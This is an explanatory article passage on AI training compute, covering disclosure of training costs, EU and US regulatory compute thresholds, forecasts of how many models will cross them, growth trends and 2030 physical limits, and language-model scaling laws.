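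Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can read the leaders' papers, train on text from the leaders' models, or know that something is possible. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

These figures are also shares of spending, which can differ from shares of FLOP. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and jobs crash. If final runs take 10% of the spending at 40% utilization, and everything else runs at 20%, final runs account for about 18% of the FLOP.

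DeepSeek's well-known cost figure of $5.576 million covers only the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. The company's technical report counts 2.788 million GPU-hours for pretraining, further training on longer texts, and post-training. It multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, rather than using the purchase price of the chips. DeepSeek states in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries. Much of the press coverage in early 2025 nevertheless compared the figure with the entire budgets of American companies.

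DeepSeek hasn't published its research spending. If its final run took the same share of compute as at the three companies above, the compute for the whole programme would have cost between about $25 million and $58 million at the same rental price. This is only an illustration, as DeepSeek may have run more or fewer experiments than they did. The $5.6 million figure is still useful to a competitor, because it is what repeating the run would cost once somebody has worked out how to do it.

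### What developers disclose

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, token count and training compute in 2020. Three years later, its technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model size, hardware, training compute and dataset details, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic haven't published totals for their flagship models either.

Developers of open-weight models can conceal less, because anyone can download the parameters, count them and see how many are active for each token. Developers can still withhold the number of training tokens, but several of the largest developers have published it. Meta reported 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8e25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and applying 6ND to the first two numbers gives the third. DeepSeek's report also allows a check by chip-hours.

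Neither group publishes much about experiments. Even the most open technical reports describe only the training run that worked. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai became public only because the companies were selling shares.

No developer of a closed frontier model released in 2026 appears to have published the model's training compute. Any figure for such a model is therefore an outside estimate, unless it is attributed to a source at the company, and readers need its method and range to judge it. Outsiders know more about companies' total spending than about individual training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That sum covers every use of the chips, so it gives only a loose upper limit on the cost of any one training run.

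The same page describes a database of more than 3,700 models, the source of most published comparisons of training compute. Its main compute column includes pretraining and any pretrained model that the developer built on, while fine-tuning has a separate column. In the article with Google DeepMind, however, Epoch AI describes its totals as pretraining plus post-training, excluding synthetic data. Comparing a recent reasoning model with an older one can therefore be misleading if their entries cover different stages.

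The database's confidence grades limit what an entry can show about a legal threshold. For the whole range to lie above 1e25, a Confident estimate (within a factor of 3) has to be at least 3e25, a Likely one (a factor of 10) 1e26 and a Speculative one (a factor of 31) 3.1e26. The database's estimate for GPT-4, about 2.1e25, is Speculative, so on its own it doesn't establish that the model is over the line. (Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the grades acquired this numerical definition in an update, so a label in an old copy of the database may mean something looser.)

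### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The provider, usually the developer, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold as having systemic risk, and a provider can contest its model's classification.

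Under Recital 111 of the Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, the total covers compute used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. For the imaginary model above, the total is 1.3e25. Epoch AI complains that regulators overlook reward models, but the EU wording is arguably broad enough to include them. It is less clear whether experiments count, since they improve the model only indirectly, by adding to the developer's knowledge.

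The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide much of the detail. They don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. An annex covers both of the usual methods, counting operations and multiplying chips by time, and allows an error of 30%. A provider that calculates 9e24 could therefore have a true total of 1.17e25, so the margin matters for models near the threshold. It is still far narrower than the margin for Epoch AI's best grade, as one would expect, since providers have their own training logs.

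The guidelines also use compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. The indicator is training compute above 1e23 FLOP together with the ability to generate text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission describes 1e23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of data, which would be about 17 trillion tokens under the 6ND formula. The indicator is not conclusive. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is outside the definition even at 1e24 FLOP.

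A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the 1e25 condition or it can foresee that the model will. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notice must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it. The Commission may therefore hold unpublished compute figures for closed models.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this depends on whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3e24 FLOP, the threshold would be 1.1e24 FLOP. A company that modifies a closed model usually can't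 know the original figure. It can then use a third of 1e25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk. For other models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a third of 1e23 FLOP.

US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 1e26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A separate rule required reporting of large computing clusters, which the order defined by speed. The order gave no formula for the training total, but Epoch AI interprets the total as covering pretraining and post-training, excluding synthetic data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

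Two states have since adopted the 1e26 threshold. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If every figure for the imaginary model were ten times larger, pretraining alone would be 9e25, below the threshold, but the total under California's law would be 1.06e26. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the compute total.

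New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 1e26 operations. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, so it would have applied to some small models distilled from large ones. Amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's.

The EU may change its compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass 1e25.

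### Is compute a sensible trigger?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds of this kind are shortsighted and likely to fail. She points out that none of the policies justified its choice of number. FLOP also measure work done on the data, which is only an indirect measure of danger. Two models can have the same total when only one has had safety training. Developers can also get around a fixed rule. Under the US order, for instance, a developer could have avoided the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

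Hooker also argues that small models increasingly beat large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. But this compares parameter counts, and a small model can still have a large compute total if its developer trains it on enough text, as with Qwen3-4B in the previous section. The example is therefore stronger evidence against using size as a trigger than against using compute. Hooker also asks whether to count every expert in a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones. This is fairly simple to answer, because a sum of the operations performed during training already includes each expert's work on the tokens it received.

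Better evidence for her view came after she wrote. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, so it tracked capability reasonably well. OpenAI then released o1, a reasoning model that scored 77% in its high setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

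OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o or said how much compute that took. o1 also does more computation before it answers, so part of the gain comes from inference. But inference doesn't count towards the threshold either, and neither do tools such as web search that a company adds at deployment. The EU's one-third rule also wouldn't cover a company that did to someone else's model what OpenAI apparently did to GPT-4o, because the company would use far less than a third of the original compute.

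Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. It correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is imperfect. They defend using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then using tests of what those models can do to choose safety measures. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

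Their case rests largely on timing and cost. A developer can calculate a model's compute before training it, when there is nothing yet to test, and a cloud company can verify the figure without seeing the data or the code. Compute also rises with spending, so a compute threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler put the compute for a 1e26 run at $70 million. That looks low, since at $2 an hour and 4e14 FLOP/s per chip the run would cost about $140 million, but most organisations couldn't afford either sum.

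If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, later tests will clear it, but they won't catch a dangerous model that the threshold missed. The dispute is therefore about how often models well below the threshold will have capabilities that worry a regulator. Heim and Koessler expected any change in this to be gradual, but reasoning training changed it faster. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear first where developers use the most compute, and recommends keeping the compute metric alongside capability tests. That seems right for identifying the leading models, but is less reassuring about the smaller models that follow them a year later.

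### How many models will cross the lines

When Hooker wrote in 2024, she could object that no deployed model had reached 1e26 and that only a handful would fall under the EU rule. The opposite problem now looks more likely. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, extrapolated the total compute going into model training and divided it among large and small models according to past patterns. These are their forecasts for the end of 2028:

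| Threshold | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 1e26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

More new models also exceed each compute threshold every year, so a regulator with enough staff for one year's models may have too few for the next year's.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length. It also projects how many notable models will be released each year, and assumes their compute will be distributed below that of the largest run as it has been since 2010. It counts xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 1e26 FLOP. Its median forecast is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

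Steady growth between those two figures would give almost 120 models at the start of 2029, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval. The agreement is mildly encouraging, though both forecasts rely on similar trends continuing. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models, if investment levels off, to 528, if it booms and spreads across many developers. Epoch AI also used some judgement in setting the investment figures, which it lowered after finding that the projected runs would together need an implausible amount of electricity.

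The number of models a regulator has to deal with could be higher than either forecast suggests. Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats post-trained versions of one base model as a single entry, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 count as one model. The notability rule excludes many models well below the frontier. At the time of the study, at least 324 models had probably passed 1e23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

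Legislators could limit how many models are covered by using a threshold that moves. Hooker proposes one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures in an index of risk. Kumar and Manning examine a threshold set relative to the largest run so far. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, their median forecast is a stable 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer planning a run can't be sure whether a moving threshold will apply, since that depends on what its rivals train in the meantime. And a model that needed scrutiny one year could have a successor with the same abilities and compute that doesn't need it the next, only because someone else has built something bigger.

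## How fast has training compute grown, and can the growth continue?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year for more than a decade. Most forecasts that use training compute start from that rate, including forecasts of how many models will cross a legal threshold. But there is much less evidence that growth has continued at this rate since mid-2025, and sustaining it until 2030 would take enormous amounts of electricity and money.

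Researchers give growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Training compute that grows by a factor of 4 each year doubles every 6 months. At a factor of 5 it doubles every 5.2 months, and at a factor of 10, every 3.6 months. Over five years, 4x annual growth multiplies compute by 1,024, and 5x annual growth multiplies it by 3,125. To find the rate, researchers usually plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the annual growth factor g.

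### The measurements since 2018

The best-known early figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute of the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5x a year by the formula above. OpenAI used a small sample of 15 systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate. It aimed to estimate each total within a factor of two or three, and it gave no confidence interval for the trend. The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows a 300,000-fold increase between a 2012 image classifier and DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system.

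Growth soon fell far behind that pace. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run would have reached about 8e28 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is nearly 4,000 times lower. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) had warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

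*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers a much larger sample of 123 milestone systems, going back to 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, close to the two-year doubling of transistor density known as Moore's law. After that, it doubled roughly every six months. Sevilla and colleagues also separated out a third group of 16 very large models, beginning with a version of AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute for this group started at about 100 times that of other models of the time, then grew more slowly. This group is the closest the study comes to tracking the frontier, but Sevilla and colleagues picked the models by intuition and only afterwards checked that they stood out statistically. They say they aren't confident in the distinction and that the slower growth might be noise.

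Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's chart implies that it took about 1.4e23 FLOP, whereas Epoch AI's current table has 6.5e20, about 200 times less. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024, estimates that simulating those games took roughly 100 times as much compute as training the network, so the lower total probably leaves the games out. With the lower total, compute grew about 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months. The choice of total also changes the estimated growth after AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, who argued that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With Epoch AI's current figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much.

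In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and a simpler definition of the frontier, which counted models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Frontier compute grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a trend with a change in slope around 2018 fitted the data better. After that, compute grew 4.2x a year excluding the two largest AlphaGo systems, or 3.3x including them. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning used far less hardware than was available, so researchers could increase compute quickly until they passed about 1e22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

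Training compute for language models grew faster than this from 2017, at about 9.5x a year, because it started from a low level. The ten largest models caught up with the rest of the field in mid-2020, around the time of GPT-3, and their growth then slowed to about 5x a year.

As a test, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP. Growth of 4x to 5x a year gives a projection of 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used 2e25. For Google's Gemini Ultra, the projection is 4e25 to 8e25 and the estimate is 5e25. The fit is good, but it slightly overstates the method's accuracy because the growth rate came from data that included both models. Data from before GPT-3 alone would have supported growth rates from about 3x to 7x a year. At those rates, the highest projection for GPT-4 is nearly nine times the lowest, though the range still includes Epoch AI's estimate.

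Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, from 2025, reports a nearly identical fit, based on 42 language models that were among the five largest when they came out. Their publication dates account for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of their compute. Among all 428 notable models since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.7x a year, but publication dates account for only 60% of the variation.

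| Study | Models | Growth per year (interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 large systems, 2012–2018 | 11.5x (none given) | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 milestone systems, 1952–2010 | 1.5x (1.3–1.6) | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 4.3x (2.5–6.9) | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 2.3x (1.6–2.9) | 9.9 months |
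| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at release, after 2018 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models, after mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Five largest language models, since 2020 | 4.8x (4.1–5.6) | 5.3 months |

The intervals reflect how widely the models scatter around each line, but they don't account for models missing from the data. If the developers of the largest models are the most likely to publish nothing, the true growth rate could be higher than any of these estimates.

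### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip for frontier models since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48 |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74–4.62 |

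The first three growth rates should multiply to give the fourth, but 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 is only 3.65. The gap arises mainly because developers often publish only one or two of the three numbers for a model, so each trend comes from a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three, the product grew 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct fit. Utilization may also have risen by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

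Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. By this measure, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and more chips for the remaining 40%. Chip speed doubles about every two years, much as training compute did before 2010. A forecast based only on chip speed would have predicted less than 6-fold growth in training compute over five years, while the actual increase was more than 1,200-fold.

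Most of the growth therefore came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. The split changes little if the frontier is defined as the top 15 models instead of the top ten, but among the top five, the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth.

### The record after Grok 4

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5e26 FLOP by an outside estimate. That is about 1,600 times GPT-3's total, so the record grew 4.2x a year between those two models. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, it grew 3.9x a year. Both rates are closer to 4x than 5x a year, although a comparison of two models depends heavily on the estimate for each.

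In late 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest model in Epoch AI's table of notable models, whose newest entry was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025. If the largest training run had grown 5x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5e27 FLOP by July 2026. Only three models in the table are above 1e26 FLOP, while Epoch AI had forecast about 30 for the start of 2027.

The table has no compute figure for any model released in 2026, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index, according to its *Our latest work*. Because these estimates are missing, the apparent halt in growth in the table is only weak evidence that training runs have stopped getting larger.

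The estimates probably stopped because outsiders lost their last resort, inferring training compute from benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, because the computation they do while answering also raises their scores. Nearly every leading model is now a reasoning model. In a list of 33 models that Epoch AI believes passed 1e25 FLOP, eight have no compute estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimates for GPT-4.5 also differ, at 6.4e25 FLOP in that list and 2.1e26 in the table of notable models.

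There are also reasons to think the largest runs did stop growing for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, as saying pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Reasoning training was a cheaper way to improve models than another enormous pretraining run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that developers were also using a lot of compute for experiments to find the best training recipe. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said on a podcast that such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and costly pretraining run.

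A lack of hardware wouldn't explain a pause of that kind. The largest known data centre in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. At 4e14 FLOP/s per H100, it could perform 2.4e27 FLOP in 100 days, almost five times the total used to train Grok 4.

Spending has also kept pace. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, and estimates that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year. If final training runs have kept the same share of spending, their compute has grown about 5.4x a year at Anthropic and 4x at OpenAI, but nobody outside the companies knows whether that share has held. The silence since Grok 4 seems more likely to reflect missing disclosure than a slowdown, but missing disclosure would also hide a real slowdown.

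### What a 2030 run would need

Five more years at 5x would turn Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP into about 1.6e30 by mid-2030. In 2024, Epoch AI looked at what the physical inputs would allow and concluded that 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which was on trend at 4x a year from the largest runs of the time. Getting from Grok 4 to 2e29 by mid-2030 takes growth of only 3.3x a year. The plain extrapolation is eight times higher. Epoch AI gave a range for each constraint, assuming that runs last two to nine months and that a single developer can get only part of the total supply:

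| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across many US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Communication delay | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Epoch AI expected **power** to be the first constraint to limit training runs. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s and needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other overhead. A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. By 2030, Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic to double that again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. On the same assumptions, a run of 1.6e30 FLOP would need about 45 gigawatts, at the top of the range Epoch AI thought one developer could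 secure across the United States. All US data centres were using about 20 gigawatts at the time.

In 2024, campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were plans for the end of the decade, but by mid-2026 the New Carlisle site already had about 1.1 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months (3.3x a year), although this trend runs to April 2028 and so relies partly on unfinished sites. In a study with the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. That would be enough for a run of 2e29 FLOP, but even 16 gigawatts is barely a third of what 1.6e30 FLOP would need.

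**Chip production** has grown towards the upper end of what Epoch AI expected. In 2024, it assumed that makers would increase output by 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so the computing power of new chips would grow between 1.9x and 2.9x a year. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI has since found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026 to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

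A nine-month training run of 1.6e30 FLOP would need about 170 million H100-equivalents, each running at 4e14 FLOP/s. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. If that stock grows 2.5x a year, it will reach almost 800 million by the end of 2029. The run would then use about a fifth of the stock, and a run of 2e29 FLOP would use less than 3%. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together.

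**Data** was the most uncertain constraint. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after deduplication. It also assumed the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. With N = D/20, the formula 6ND becomes 0.3D², so using the whole web once allows a run of about 8e28 FLOP. A run of 1.6e30 FLOP would need 2.3 quadrillion tokens, more than four times what the web holds even before filtering for quality. Training on the same text several times would help, as would adding images and video, which Epoch AI thought could contribute the equivalent of roughly another 400 trillion tokens.

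The largest known training sets then held about 15 trillion tokens, but Alibaba has since trained even the small Qwen3-4B on 36 trillion. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out around 2027 to 2029. But text has also become less of a constraint because a growing part of training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own material. Epoch AI guessed in 2024 that replacing natural text with equally useful synthetic text might double the compute a model needs. The broader definitions of training compute would include this doubled total, so a shortage of text could raise the figures without improving the models.

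**Communication delay** sets a limit that extra chips can't remove. Chips can share the work on a batch of text, but the next batch has to wait until the parameters have been updated, and within a batch each layer has to wait for the one before. Developers can use bigger batches, but increasing them beyond a certain size helps little. Suppose a run of 1.6e30 FLOP trains a model with 115 trillion parameters and 500 layers on 2.3 quadrillion tokens. With 60 million tokens per batch, which people have speculated was GPT-4's largest batch size, the run needs about 38 million batches. Epoch AI estimated a minimum delay of 270 to 400 microseconds per layer for runs of about this size or larger. At 400 microseconds, the delay alone adds up to 89 days. That is uncomfortable but possible, so delay is unlikely to stop developers before 2030.

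Spreading a run over distant sites adds further delay. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that signals would take about 0.11 seconds per batch to make two trips around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking US data centres, which would still allow 240 million batches in 300 days. The links also need to carry a lot of data, but laying more fibre costs little compared with the chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, and Google has done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The calculation doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where delays could be worse because a model has to write its answers one token at a time before it can learn from them.

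### How long a run can last

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth, and that source will run out soon. A developer that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and methods of the starting date, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3x a year and the computing power per dollar 1.35x. If a run has to finish by a fixed date and lasts L years, its result is then proportional to

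L × (3 × 1.35)^(−L)

The first term rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, with older technology. The product is greatest at L = 1/ln 4.05, or about 0.72 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's 90% interval is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI also projected that runs would reach a more generous limit of one year in March 2029. Neither limit is strict. Developers can add new chips partway through a run, and if progress slows, they lose less by committing early. But companies that want to release a new model every few months may keep their runs well under nine months.

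Once runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only as fast as the clusters do. The decomposition above gives 1.69 × 1.41, or 2.4x a year, for chip numbers and chip speed together. A separate fit to 19 frontier language models since 2020 gives 3.2x a year, with an interval of 2.3x to 4.3x. If compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4 until May 2027 and then 2.4x or 3.2x a year, the largest run in mid-2030 would use between 1.5e29 and 3.7e29 FLOP. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 2e29, which it reached by a quite different method. A developer could still sustain 5x growth by expanding its clusters faster, but it would need a growing share of the world's chips.

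### Construction times and spending

Spending more can't shorten every delay in expanding the power supply. Epoch AI found in 2024 that gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but the most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five. New transformers could take two years to arrive, a new plant waited about five years on average for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically took ten. Epoch AI concluded that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead. A nine-month training run that ends in mid-2030 has to begin in late 2029, so its developer would need to decide on the power supply between late 2024 and late 2026. Any supply that developers have not ordered by now will be hard to have ready in time, unless they can generate power on site and avoid the grid.

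Power is fairly cheap compared with the chips. Epoch AI estimated that gas plants and fuel would add about 20% to the cost of H100s, and perhaps 40% by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more energy-efficient.

The chips and buildings are the main expense. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle site at $35 billion, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If the cost per H100-equivalent keeps falling at the rate of the last few years, it will drop to roughly a third of that by late 2029. The 21 million H100-equivalents needed for a nine-month run of 2e29 FLOP would then cost about $350 billion, which agrees with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of hundreds of billions. The 170 million needed for 1.6e30 FLOP would cost almost $3 trillion.

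Such sums might be possible, given how fast spending has grown. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If that rate quadrupled each year for another three years, it would reach about $2.5 trillion a year, which only an AI industry with revenue on a similar scale could pay for. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' compute to keep growing faster than the world's total AI compute for a few years, as they take a larger share of it. It thinks growth at this pace would then depend on AI transforming the economy.

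Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still considers continued exponential growth to 2030 feasible. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The physical limits don't rule out growth of 5x a year, but the cost and the limit on how long a training run can last both make growth closer to 3x a year more likely in the second half of the period.

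*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a sharper slowdown, with compute growing three to four times more slowly, beginning between 2027 and 2029. If that means dividing the exponent by three or four, growth would fall from 5x a year to about 1.5x to 1.7x. It could hardly fall much further without a cut in spending, because a fixed budget still buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year. At that rate, a fivefold increase would take more than five years.

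## Does more training compute produce a more capable model?

Among models built in similar ways, more training compute reliably lowers the loss and usually raises benchmark scores. But the gain from each extra FLOP shrinks as the total grows, and developers have found other ways to improve a model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was clearly better than GPT-4.5 and probably used less training compute.

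### Scaling laws

Researchers fit a scaling law to the losses of many models and then use it to predict the loss of a larger one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They varied model size, the amount of text, training length, and model shape (many narrow layers or a few wide ones). Shape had little effect on loss, which fell as a power law in each of the other quantities, meaning that it forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With the best model size for each amount of compute, C, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), so ten times as much compute cut it by about 11%.

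Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a bigger model rather than on more text. For ten times the compute, they suggested 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3, from the same year, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the results in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and varied the model size within each. A tiny model trained on a lot of text does badly, and so does a huge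 one trained on very little, so a plot of loss against size is U-shaped and its lowest point gives the best size. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The last two terms together make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

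The first two analyses showed that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60%.

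Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's team had erred by using the same learning rate schedule for training runs of every length. Porian and colleagues reproduced both results in 2024 and instead attributed the difference between them to details such as uncounted operations in the model's last layer and poorly tuned settings for small models.

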